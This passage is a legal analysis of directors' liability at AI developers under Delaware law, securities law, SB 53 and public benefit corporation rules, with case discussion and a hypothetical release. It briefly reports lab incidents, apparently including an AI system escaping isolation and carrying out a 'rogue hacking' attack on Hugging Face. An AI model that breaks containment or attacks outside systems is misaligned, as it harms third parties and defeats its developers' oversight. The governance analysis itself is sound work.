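Much less is known about the other boards. There appears to be no public account of when the directors of Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta heard about their companies' incidents, or of what they did. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Its scaling policy requires updates to the board on reported breaches of the policy, but an accident during testing might not be a breach. Not For Private Gain describes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta as accidents in which the companies failed to isolate models properly, and considers OpenAI's the most serious. The lack of a public account is not evidence that the directors ignored the incidents, and a stockholder would currently have little to allege in a complaint.

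### The first lawsuits

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices. Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state's allegations are against the company, not its directors, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

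The suit could still help stockholders later. The Unfair Competition Law is positive law, and a ruling that OpenAI violated it would remove the argument that the company had only taken a business risk. The law allows claims based on violations of other laws, but press accounts of the complaint don't mention SB 53. A public nuisance ruling would be less useful for proving bad faith, because the concept is so broad that directors may not know the company has created a nuisance until a court rules that it has.

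The case also gives some idea of the possible harm to the company. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, as Bonk reported in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices, and either order could cost much more than the penalties.

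Coleman, King and Janvier wrote in *Operational AI Washing* (June 2026) that Delaware had no final decision applying the duty of oversight to failures of AI governance. They expect its courts to apply the existing rules unchanged when the first cases arrive. That is a reasonable prediction about the legal test, but the existing rules don't settle whether severe AI risk is more like the risk of contaminated food or the risk of a bad mortgage.

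A suit against Alphabet's directors may be the closest case so far. A stockholder alleges in a California federal court that the board is ignoring red flags about how Google trains its AI models, Eslinger (2026) reported on 12 November. Google allegedly misleads the public and unlawfully uses creative works, images and voiceprints, which has led to a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data.

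The case could show whether a court will treat lawsuits over AI training as red flags that directors must address. It could also show how much a board needs to do while courts are still working out when training on copyrighted material is legal. Directors who reasonably believe a practice is lawful aren't knowingly breaking the law, even if a court later disagrees.

But the suit avoids the hardest problems that a claim about catastrophic risk would face. Copyright and biometric privacy laws apply to Google whatever its safety framework contains, so the court doesn't have to decide whether breaking a framework breaks the law. Copyright owners can sue Google directly, and some state laws let people sue over misuse of their biometric data, so the harm to the company is easier to see than it would be under SB 53. The complaint, as reported, also doesn't concern models that escape control or help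 with weapons.

A federal court in California would normally apply Delaware law to the duties of a Delaware company's directors, but a ruling in the stockholder's favour wouldn't bind Delaware's judges. The court could also avoid deciding whether AI created any special duty of oversight by dismissing the suit on the ground that the stockholder should first have asked Alphabet's board to bring it.

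## Does formal adoption raise or lower directors' liability?

Formal adoption usually lowers directors' liability, as long as they keep asking whether the company follows the framework. If they approve it and then forget about it, the vote can increase their liability, because it leaves a record that they knew the risk was important and knew what the company had promised to do about it.

### How a vote protects directors

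The original Caremark case shows that a written policy can help protect directors from liability. From 1989, the company's predecessor gave employees a guide to contracts with doctors, which lawyers usually reviewed every year. Every version prohibited payments for referring patients. The guide didn't prevent the federal case against the company, but it counted in the directors' favour. So did an internal audit plan and a rule requiring regional officers to approve contracts, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009). A company can apparently break its own policy on a large scale without its directors having acted in bad faith, if they made a real effort to get employees to follow it.

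Adopting a framework also gives directors a decision that the business judgment rule can protect. The rule covers even a deliberate decision to do nothing, but it doesn't help directors who never considered the matter. Stockholders of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, challenged a pay award to its chief executive and criticised the board's process. The Court of Chancery deferred to the directors because they had no conflict of interest and "showed up and took steps to make a reasoned decision", according to *Chancery Court Dismisses Derivative Challenge to The Trade Desk CEO's Compensation Award* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). A board without conflicts that debated a rule for releasing AI models could expect similar deference, even from a judge who disagreed with the result.

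A framework makes it easier for directors to use Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, which protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. If the framework names the people who test models and report the results, a director can point to a report from the person responsible for it. TransUnion's directors benefited similarly from the advice of a lawyer with experience of their regulator's enforcement actions, as McCarter & English note. The court treated the board's efforts as good faith even though the regulator thought the company had failed to comply.

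But Shapira concludes from a 2023 ruling on Walmart's opioid sales that relying on advisers doesn't always protect directors. They are probably safe if their advisers tell them that the company is complying with the law, even if the advisers are wrong, but probably not if they are told that the company is breaking the law and that the likely penalty is small. A memo explaining that a release would violate California's SB 53 and cost at most $1 million would therefore be worse for the directors than no memo, because it would prove that they knew about the violation.

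A director also can't reasonably rely on a lawyer's view of whether a model can hack into a power station's systems. Section 141(e) protects only directors. The chief executive can still argue that relying on the safety team was reasonable, but without the statute's protection.

### How the same vote can count against them

A company's own statements can settle whether a risk is central to its business. In the McDonald's case, the court noted that the code of conduct stressed respectful workplaces and that the company called itself "America's best first job". The court didn't need to infer that sexual harassment was a mission-critical risk because, as the judge put it, "The company said it." An AI developer's board that adopts a framework for catastrophic risk will find it very hard to argue later that the subject was peripheral.

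This argument hardly depends on the framework at Anthropic, because the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gives its public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A judge who considers a risk central is also more willing to infer bad faith from a weak response to a warning. Shapira suggests that for such risks even yellow flags may require action, although the second Boeing ruling, issued after his article, supports the opposite view.

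A framework also makes directors aware of more problems. If it requires outside testing, someone has to write down the results, and if it requires breaches to be reported to the board, directors will receive those reports. They then have to respond or explain later why they didn't. A board with no framework would receive fewer warnings, so its members would have fewer to answer for, but going without one is otherwise much more dangerous.

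Coleman and colleagues, who defend companies against such suits, describe board records as the main evidence for both the stockholders and the company. They compare two sets of minutes for the same meeting. The first says only that the chief technology officer gave an update on AI and that the board took no action. The second says that directors asked about a backlog in checking models, requested written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up for November. Coleman and colleagues are right that the second set protects directors much better, but only if the answers arrive and the directors read them. If November's minutes don't mention the backlog, stockholders can use the records as evidence that the board knew about a problem and dropped it.

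AmerisourceBergen's directors hired a law firm to examine whether the company was breaking rules on repackaging drugs. For years afterwards, the minutes of the board and its audit committee did not mention the firm's findings. The Court of Chancery counted this against the directors. It also inferred that they knew of the problem because they had signed the annual report, which mentioned the Justice Department's subpoena.

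Improving a framework can also create legal risk. After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board created a committee on aircraft safety. In 2021, the court took this as a sign that the board had previously had no proper system. Shapira reasonably objects that such reasoning discourages boards from fixing problems. An AI developer that tightened its release rules after an accident could expect stockholders to cite the new rules as proof that the old ones were inadequate. But the Boeing committee later became the board's best defence, so directors who are planning for the long term should still create a similar one.

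### When breaking the company's own policy counts as bad faith

A breach of company policy isn't normally bad faith. Stock exchange listing rules and industry guidelines don't count as positive law in oversight cases, and an internal policy has even less legal force. Directors can usually let the company break a contract and pay damages if that is better for business, so it would be odd if they had less freedom to depart from a policy they wrote themselves.

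No Delaware oversight ruling appears to have treated a breach of a voluntary policy as bad faith in itself. In the McDonald's case, the code of conduct showed that harassment was a central risk, but the judge didn't hold the directors liable for breaches of the code. The directors won because they had hired consultants, revised policies and started new training when they learned of the problem.

*Garfield v. Allen*, a 2022 case about the office-supply company ODP, comes closest to the opposite result. The board gave the chief executive more shares than the company's pay plan allowed. A stockholder pointed this out in a letter to the directors, who left the award in place. The Court of Chancery held that their decision not to fix the violation after receiving the letter could amount to bad faith. The judge recognised that this could let stockholders create their own claims by sending letters,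 but he thought the source of the warning didn't matter.

A stockholder of an AI developer could try the same thing by writing to the directors about a release that broke the framework, but the comparison with ODP is imperfect. ODP's stockholders had approved the pay plan, so the directors had no power to exceed its limits. A board that adopted a safety framework can amend it, and a judge might see the board's silence as an informal decision to allow an exception. That view would be less convincing if the framework required a formal vote for every exception, or if the directors had told the public that there were no exceptions.

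A policy breach can most clearly become bad faith when a statute requires the company to follow the policy, as SB 53 does. Even then, the breach has to be serious. Dechert quotes the TransUnion court's test, which requires "legal violations so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith". Releasing a model without required testing could meet that standard, but publishing the test results two days late wouldn't.

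Directors may still face stockholder claims after an outside body finds that the company complied with the law. After a trial over AmerisourceBergen's opioid sales, a federal court found that the company had followed the rules. Delaware's Supreme Court still allowed the stockholders' claims to continue, on what Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* calls "somewhat technical grounds". A favourable compliance audit of an AI developer would be useful evidence for its directors, but it would not make them immune from such claims.

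### What the company tells investors

Adoption can also create liability under federal securities law. Rule 10b-5, the main securities fraud rule, prohibits knowingly or recklessly making false or misleading statements that matter to investors. A published framework contains many statements, and the company's lawyers will want to know which ones an investor could sue over.

Statements of values carry fairly little legal risk. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct, and investors argued that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because a code expresses how a company wants people to behave and doesn't guarantee that everyone will.

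Descriptions of what a company actually does are riskier. In 2018, a federal judge in New York allowed investors to sue Signet Jewelers over a code that described how the company made employment decisions, because the complaint alleged that managers demanded sex in exchange for promotions. Investors in the coal company Massey were also able to sue over its statements about mine safety after an explosion killed 29 miners, and that case settled for $265 million.

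SolarWinds is the most useful comparison for an AI developer. Its website carried a "Security Statement" that described its rules on passwords and on employees' access to its systems. In 2024, a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission pursue a fraud claim over this statement against the company and its head of information security, but dismissed claims over vaguer assurances in press releases and blog posts. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. SolarWinds' directors had defeated the oversight claim in Delaware, but the head of information security spent years defending himself against the federal fraud claim.

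A company could be sued for falsely stating that "outside testers confirm our safeguards before every release," but "we take safety seriously" is nearly impossible to sue over because it is too vague to prove false. A promise about the future falls between the two. If the company meant it at the time, breaking it later isn't fraud, but continuing to publish it as current practice might be.

Under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under Rule 10b-5. Investors would find it easier to portray directors as the makers of a published framework if they voted to approve its text and publication than if they only heard about it. If the minutes also record reports of breaches, investors have evidence that the directors knew the published text was false. Coleman and colleagues warn that directors can become defendants when board papers reveal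 a gap that the company's public statements conceal.

Anthropic's planned share sale brings in a stricter rule, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Directors can be liable under it for material misstatements in a registration statement even if they didn't intend to mislead anyone, though a director who investigated reasonably has a defence. The S-1's cover refers to Anthropic's "commitment" to AI safety, and courts tend to excuse such general language. A statement that the board approves every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy would be riskier, because investors could check it against the minutes. So a company that presents board votes to investors as a safeguard has to make sure the votes happen.

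### One release, four boards

The invented developer has a single framework, which it also uses to comply with SB 53. Under the framework, outside testers must confirm the safeguards before the developer releases a model that can break into well-defended systems, and only the board can change this condition. The testers have asked for six more weeks. A competitor is about to launch, and the executives want to rely on the company's own tests instead. The developer releases the model early, criminals use it to shut down a hospital group, and the developer loses contracts worth $200 million. Its charter exculpates directors and officers as far as the law allows.

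| What the board did | Standard of review | Likely outcome | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because executives loosened the condition without telling it | Duty of oversight for directors; duties of care and loyalty for officers | Directors win if they had a working reporting system; officers could lose | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework |
| Approved the change after a documented debate | Business judgment rule | Dismissal | Nobody, unless officers misled the board |
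| Approved the change knowing that the company was already in breach | Duty of loyalty, without the business judgment rule or exculpation | The claim probably survives a motion to dismiss | Directors who voted for it and officers who proposed it |
| Adopted the framework and never asked about it again | Duty of oversight | Uncertain, and worst if no safety reports reached the board | All the directors and the officer in charge of the framework |

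**The executives act alone.** The directors didn't make this decision, so the stockholders would have to show a bad-faith failure of oversight. That will be difficult if a committee received regular safety reports and the executives left the change out of them, because Delaware law doesn't require directors to detect every deception.

The officers are at greater risk of liability. They knew that only the board could change the condition, and by ignoring this they made the company break SB 53 as well as its own rules. Potter Anderson's *Hampshire Group Ltd. v. Kuttner* describes a case in which the Court of Chancery found two officers of a clothing company disloyal for consciously causing the company to violate the law and for certifying inaccurate accounts. An officer who approves such a release without looking at it could also be liable. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Dweck v. Nasser* (2012)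 describes a ruling against an officer of a children's clothing company who had approved a colleague's expenses without proper consideration and so failed to act when he knew he had to.

If the framework had let the chief executive change the condition, the officers would have broken neither the framework nor SB 53. The stockholders could then argue only that the officers had been careless, and would have to prove gross negligence. Exculpation wouldn't protect the officers in a suit on the company's behalf, but six weeks of rushed in-house testing might not amount to gross negligence.

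Officers often escape liability on procedural grounds, because the court normally lets directors who face no serious risk of liability themselves decide whether the company should sue. In 2021 the court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers on this ground, even though it severely criticised top managers. Officers face more risk when control of the company changes. Hampshire itself sued its former officers, and Segway sued its former president after new owners took over, although Segway's claim failed because it concerned ordinary business problems.

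**The board debates the change and approves it.** This is the safest position for everyone. The directors read the in-house results, hear from a tester who opposes the change, ask how long the competitor's lead would last, and vote seven to two in favor. The company publishes the amendment and its reasons within the thirty days SB 53 allows. The hospital attack shows that the decision was wrong, but a wrong decision isn't a breach of duty. Even if the debate was careless, exculpation would protect the directors from damages.

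Officers who misled the board would be vulnerable to liability. If the safety chief knew that the in-house tests had missed a serious flaw and left the flaw off the slides, the directors could rely on section 141(e), and the safety chief would have to explain the omission. Any director who also knew about the flaw would lose the statute's protection.

**The board knowingly lets a breach continue.** Three weeks before the board meeting, executives gave forty customers access to the model while testers were still working. The directors learn this from a slide, and the general counsel confirms that it breaches the company's SB 53 framework. The board votes to drop the testing condition starting the following month and lets the forty customers keep their access in the meantime.

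Dropping the condition is lawful, but knowingly allowing the violation to continue for a month breaks the law, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect a decision to do that. SB 53 looks much more like a prohibition than a price for violations, because it orders developers to comply with their frameworks and its penalties increase with the severity of the violation. The directors might argue that the penalties are modest enough to be just a price. Shapira accepts that some laws work this way, such as parking rules that a delivery company breaks whenever the fine is cheaper than arriving late.

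The outcome would also depend on timing. If the criminals were among the forty customers and attacked the hospitals during that month, the loss would follow directly from the violation. If they signed up after the amendment took effect, the directors could argue that the loss came from a lawful release. Stockholders might then try to recover bonuses that executives earned from the early sales, because a claim for a disloyal officer's gains doesn't require proof that the company lost money.

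The directors would have a good defense if they cut off the forty customers until the amendment takes effect, which would make them resemble the McDonald's directors. They would also have one if the general counsel honestly believed that the framework allowed limited access before testing finished. A disagreement about what the framework means would help the directors considerably if it was real and not invented by the lawyers after the attack, as "minor interpretive differences" with a regulator helped TransUnion's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

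**The board adopts the framework and forgets it.** The directors approved the framework in January 2026, and it doesn't appear in the board's minutes for the next eighteen months. During that time, the executives skipped outside testing for two earlier models and then for this one, without amending the framework.

The stockholders still have to prove that the directors knew they were failing to do their job, not just that they forgot. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this standard to Capital One's board in *Reiter v. Fairbank* (2016). But the directors here had identified a grave risk, approved a test for managing it and never asked for a result, so a judge could reasonably infer that they preferred not to know. In the Kandi Technologies case, the court looked past the "trappings of oversight" to how often the audit committee met and how long it spent on the company's accounts.

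The SolarWinds ruling, which excused poor reporting to the full board, is the best precedent for these directors. But SolarWinds' committee responsible for cybersecurity had met, received presentations and updated its charter, and the attackers were outsiders. The ruling would do little to help the hypothetical developer's directors if none of them received any reports and the company's own executives broke the law.

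The officer in charge of the framework also risks liability. Willkie's *2023 Delaware Year End Review* (2024) reports that the court in the McDonald's litigation refused to dismiss a claim that the head of human resources had consciously ignored warnings about harassment. Outside testing is as clearly the responsibility of an AI developer's safety chief as harassment was of that officer. If the safety chief knew that the company was skipping the tests and told nobody, the board's lack of interest would be a weak defense.

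### Does fear of liability lead to vague frameworks?

Critics of tougher liability argue that it makes boards prefer a vague framework, or none. No study appears to have tested this on AI developers, and the evidence from other companies is mixed. Fear of liability probably makes published wording vaguer, but it is much less likely to stop directors from voting on a framework.

Directors face little risk of having to pay with their own money. A 2006 study by Black, Cheffins and Klausner, which Shapira cites, found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors of public companies had done so. The study predates the recent run of oversight cases, and settlements have since grown. Before 2019, no oversight suit was among the largest derivative settlements, but by 2023 five were in the top ten. Insurance usually covers most of the cost, though directors still face the publicity.

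Lawyers who advise boards mostly tell them to do more. Shapira counted five posts about oversight duties on Harvard's corporate governance forum in the ten years before the Blue Bell ruling and thirty-five in the four years after it. The main advice in these posts was to put compliance higher on the agenda and to document the discussion. He also quotes a warning that the traditional practice of keeping minutes short and uninformative no longer makes sense.

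The same is true of advice on AI. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) recommends a comprehensive policy that the board reviews periodically. The firm argues that AI regulation is so fragmented that directors have no baseline for knowing whether they have done enough. This is somewhat overstated for frontier developers, who at least know that SB 53 requires them to have a framework, but the uncertainty is a reason for directors to build a good record. Law firms profit from this work, but their enthusiasm for such policies makes it unlikely that many boards are refusing to adopt them because of legal advice.

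Companies are under pressure to use vague language because investors and attorneys general can enforce precise language. A framework that promises "appropriate testing" gives them much less to enforce than one that promises six weeks with outside testers. Frequent board votes don't prevent cautious wording. Anthropic's directors vote often, yet the company avoids calling its safety goals "hard commitments", though liability may not be the reason.

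A vaguely worded framework carries its own risk for directors. If nobody can tell whether the company has broken it, a director who relies on a report of compliance learns almost nothing. A board worried about liability would do better to make fewer, more precise commitments and check that the company keeps each one.

### Which failure costs directors more?

Directors face a greater risk of liability if they adopt a framework and don't follow up than if they never adopt one. Delaware doesn't require directors to vote on a safety policy. If executives issue the framework, a board committee hears every quarter whether the company is following it, and the directors respond to bad news, the lack of a vote should hardly matter in an oversight suit. A vote won't substitute for monitoring if the directors hear nothing afterward. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* calls adoption "only the first step",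 and the cases support that view.

A board that neither adopts a framework nor receives safety reports faces at least as much risk of liability, but the risk comes from the missing reports. The Delaware Supreme Court faulted Blue Bell's directors for having no system to monitor food safety. Formally adopting a hygiene manual would have done little to protect them if they had never discussed hygiene again.

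Formally adopting a framework slightly changes the defence of a board that then receives no safety reports. The board can show that it once made an effort, which might defeat a claim that it never tried to set up an oversight system. But it will struggle more than a board that adopted nothing to answer a claim that it knowingly stopped paying attention, because its resolution shows that it understood what needed monitoring. A recurring agenda item, with a named officer required to report every departure from the framework, would remove most of that risk.

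## Does public benefit corporation law make boards answerable for weakening a safety framework?

Public benefit corporation (PBC) law barely makes boards answerable for weakening a safety framework. Delaware requires PBC directors to balance profit against other people's interests, but it protects almost any balance they strike, as long as they inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. A board can therefore loosen a safety framework after a proper discussion without breaching PBC law. OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on safety matters, but only because two state attorneys general negotiated it.

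### What the statute requires

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC to name in its charter at least one specific public benefit, which the company chooses. The benefit can be a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on almost any group or interest other than the stockholders as stockholders. An AI developer could promise never to release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, and a judge could apply that promise fairly easily. But Anthropic and OpenAI both chose far broader benefits.

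Section 365 requires directors to balance the company's public benefit against the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects, but it doesn't rank the three or set a method for weighing them.

Most of section 365 limits this duty. Directors don't owe it to the intended beneficiaries or to anyone the company might hurt. Under a safe harbour, a director's decision on the balance satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares doesn't normally count as a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests hasn't acted in bad faith under the usual exculpation clause, so the clause still protects them from damages.

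Section 366 requires the company to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards, and the law doesn't require an independent audit, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out.

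If the invented developer sent its statement in December 2026 and loosened its framework a month later, stockholders might not receive another statement until December 2028. That statement could omit the change if the board measured progress by the number of safety papers its staff published. Safety-minded stockholders therefore have good reason to ask the board to make the framework itself the standard, because the board would then have to report facts about whether the company met it. The charter or bylaws can also require more frequent statements, publication or outside certification, but the statute leaves all of these optional.

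### The first ruling on the balancing duty

Delaware created public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, but its courts gave no direct guidance on their directors' duties until 29 July 2026. That day, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed a suit against three directors of MPower, a PBC that lends to international students.

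MPower urgently needed cash to comply with the terms of its existing debt. Two of its lenders offered new financing that would convert their old loans into shares and raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for alternatives and approved the deal. Stockholders with more than half the shares had objected and asked for a vote, but never got one.

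When the directors of an ordinary company sell control of it, Delaware's *Revlon* doctrine requires them to seek the best price for stockholders, and judges review whether they acted reasonably. Cook held that a PBC's directors can't pursue price alone, because section 365 requires them to balance other interests. He left open whether judges should still apply the stricter review, since the safe harbour was enough to decide the case.

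The stockholders had conceded that the committee had no conflict. They complained that it should have searched harder for a better deal, but that concerned only their own financial interests. Cook reasoned that to show the directors were uninformed, the stockholders also had to address the other interests the committee was supposed to balance. He treated the "sound judgment" condition as a test for waste. A plaintiff can rarely meet that test, which requires the company to have received essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received the money it needed.

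This was an easy case for the directors. The stockholders also conceded that they had no evidence of gross negligence. They hadn't asked to inspect the board's records, and they argued only in a later brief that the committee had never balanced any interests. A case would be harder for directors if the stockholder had minutes showing that nobody mentioned the public.

### Why a vote to loosen a framework would probably stand

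Suppose the invented AI developer is a PBC whose charter promises the safe development of advanced AI. Its nine directors discuss the ninety-day amendment to its rule on stopping training for two hours, then approve it. The amendment could bring in revenue sooner, but it increases the risk to outsiders and arguably works against the stated benefit. The decision therefore involves the three-way balance, and the safe harbour is available.

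The directors must be informed. After *Drakes Landing*, a careful general counsel would make sure the briefing covered what the delay would cost, who could get hurt if the model escaped, and how the change fitted the charter. The court would probably ask only whether the directors were grossly negligent, because Cook considered a stricter test only for a change in control. Two hours with the safety chief and a tester who opposed the amendment should easily be enough to pass the gross negligence test.

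Directors must also be disinterested. Directors of AI developers often own shares, and faster training could make those shares more valuable, but section 365 doesn't treat ordinary share ownership as a conflict. This rule is generous in the case of an AI developer, because owning shares gives a director an obvious reason to favour profit over safety.

Finally, the decision must be one that a person of sound judgment could approve. The company gains ninety days of training, so the amendment isn't waste, even if the risk is foolish. A stockholder could argue that waste is the wrong test for a decision that endangers lives, since the statute refers to sound judgment, not to what the company received in return. The comparison with waste is natural in a dispute about financing, but another judge might accept the stockholder's argument in an extreme safety case.

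If the directors meet all these conditions, they haven't breached their fiduciary duties, so the court has no reason to award damages or order the board to restore the old rule. Without a breach, the stockholders also can't sue an investor for helping the directors commit one. Cook dismissed the claims against MPower's lenders on that ground. Stockholders must also meet an ownership threshold before they can sue to enforce the balance.

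### What would change the result

A conflict of interest would matter most. Suppose one of the nine directors runs the cloud company that would sell the developer its computing power for the extra ninety days. That director would probably lose the safe harbour and could face a claim of disloyalty. A director wouldn't have a conflict merely because an investor that wants the change had nominated them. The court would require a closer tie, such as a job or a financial stake.

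The directors' position is also weaker if they approve the amendment by e-mail in an afternoon, after reading a memo that covers only lost revenue. A stockholder could then argue that they knew about only one of the three interests and ignored the others. But the stockholder probably couldn't recover damages from directors who had no conflict of interest, because section 365 preserves their exculpation. Cook thought that directors who made no attempt to balance the interests might conceivably have acted in bad faith, but noted that section 365 seems to block this argument.

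The stockholder could still ask the court to suspend the amendment, but would have to act quickly. MPower's stockholders sued on 6 August 2025, the court refused to expedite the case, and it decided the case almost a year later, long after a ninety-day extension would have ended.

Ordinary corporate law, including the duty of oversight, applies to PBCs unless the PBC provisions change it. The PBC safe harbour protects a director's informed decision. Directors who make no decision can't rely on it, so it would do little for a board whose executives changed the framework on their own. This gives a PBC's directors a small additional reason to vote on amendments themselves.

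Directors who knew that the amended rule would break California's SB 53 would have a much weaker defence. The safe harbour has no express exception for illegal decisions, but a Delaware judge would be unlikely to accept knowingly breaking the law as a way of balancing interests.

### Anthropic's purpose clause

Anthropic's charter, as amended in May 2026, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA. The 2021 charter promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Both versions include the word "responsibly", which is probably the most useful word for a stockholder who objects to a weaker safety framework. But directors can reasonably disagree about what responsible development requires.

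Anthropic's founders also hold a belief that makes the clause harder to use against a board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together, and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director could therefore vote to loosen a rule that slows the company down and sincerely say that this serves the mission. The founders may be right, but their theory lets a director use the same commercial argument to claim a benefit for both stockholders and humanity.

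Anthropic says in the documents for its planned share sale that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all three interests, CNA reported. It warns investors that the board may not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour. But the same protection would cover a board that resolved every close question in their favour.

Anthropic has tried to address this by changing who chooses the directors. In its explanation of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic says directors usually answer to stockholders, who elect and remove them, can hold them to their legal duties, and often pay them in shares. Of these, PBC status changes only the legal duties. Most of Anthropic's directors answer to the Trust instead of stockholders, and the Trust's special shares carry no right to profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes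 for the remaining directors, according to Anthropic's S-1 registration statement.

The S-1 also covers the possibility that someone who doesn't share Anthropic's mission acquires the Trust's shares. Directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That would be a weak substitute for the Trust, because the new holder could elect directors who struck a very different balance, and the safe harbour would protect them too.

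### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, which gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California unusual power over its plans. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so it didn't need the same kind of clearance to become a public benefit corporation.

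OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. Both attorneys general then dropped their objections in return for commitments, and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025. Delaware's terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), while the California Attorney General (2025) signed a more detailed memorandum with the company.

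The most important commitment is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". California's memorandum applies the same rule to decisions by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and OpenAI has written the rule for the PBC's board into the PBC's charter. If the ninety-day amendment came before that board, a director couldn't properly vote for it on the ground that a competitor was about to win a large customer, though a director at Anthropic could legitimately consider that.

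But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", which is broad enough to justify many decisions. Directors might argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful developers. The rule excludes some reasons for loosening a framework, but a director can often find another reason for the same vote. OpenAI must also decide whether a matter such as a launch date is a safety issue or an ordinary commercial question.

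The same rule could leave OpenAI's directors without the safe harbour. The statute protects decisions that involve the three-way balance, and on safety matters OpenAI's charter replaces that balance with a single objective. Directors could still rely on the business judgment rule, but a director who knowingly approved weaker safeguards for the sake of revenue would be defying the charter, which is much closer to bad faith than striking an unwise balance. A stockholder might respond that a charter can't remove a balance that the statute makes compulsory. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

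The SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. So if executives raised a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the committee could still block a model that passed under the new one. But the committee is not obliged to use this power, so the safeguard depends on the directors' willingness to act.

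The committee's power to stop training is less clear. Both documents mention halting releases, but the ninety-day amendment concerns a model still in training. Under California's memorandum, the committee must also have "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, which could cover training and perhaps amendments to the framework. The right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the recapitalisation, so its scope depends partly on how the committee worked then, which outsiders can't easily check.

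| | Delaware's PBC statute | OpenAI's agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| What directors consider on safety | Stockholders' financial interests, affected people's interests and the stated benefit | Only the mission |
| Who can stop a release | No special provision, so the board under its general powers | The SSC as well, even if the risk thresholds permit release |
| Reporting on the public benefit | To stockholders, at least every two years | To the public, at least every year |
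| Changing the public benefit | No outside approval | The Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California's attorney general |
| Regular contact with public officials | None | Senior staff available to California quarterly, and a committee of Foundation directors twice a year |

OpenAI can't withdraw from California's memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court would decide any dispute about it. The statute has no similar provisions. The memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before agreeing to move its headquarters out of California, but not before changing its safety framework, even to raise the threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a new approval procedure but probably not a new threshold.

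The terms also rely heavily on people who serve on both boards. The committee's chair must stay off the PBC's board, but can observe its meetings and must receive the information its directors get. Delaware requires at least one other Foundation director to be off the PBC's board within a year, a condition that Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to satisfy. California asks for a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025. The PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide the annual training that directors on both boards must take on their duties to the mission.

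Critics doubt that these terms will change much. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The SSC chair's later testimony about delays to models is some evidence against his claim, though it doesn't show whether the committee would win a serious dispute with the chief executive.

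The law professor Jesse Fried argues that the restructuring hasn't solved OpenAI's underlying problem (Fortune, 2026). According to the paper behind that article, the guardians of a company's mission may hurt its investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. The paper compares them with the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's, who could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. This is a fair objection to giving a few directors more power and assuming they will use it well. At OpenAI, though, the attorneys general keep some oversight of those directors.

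### Permission to put safety first

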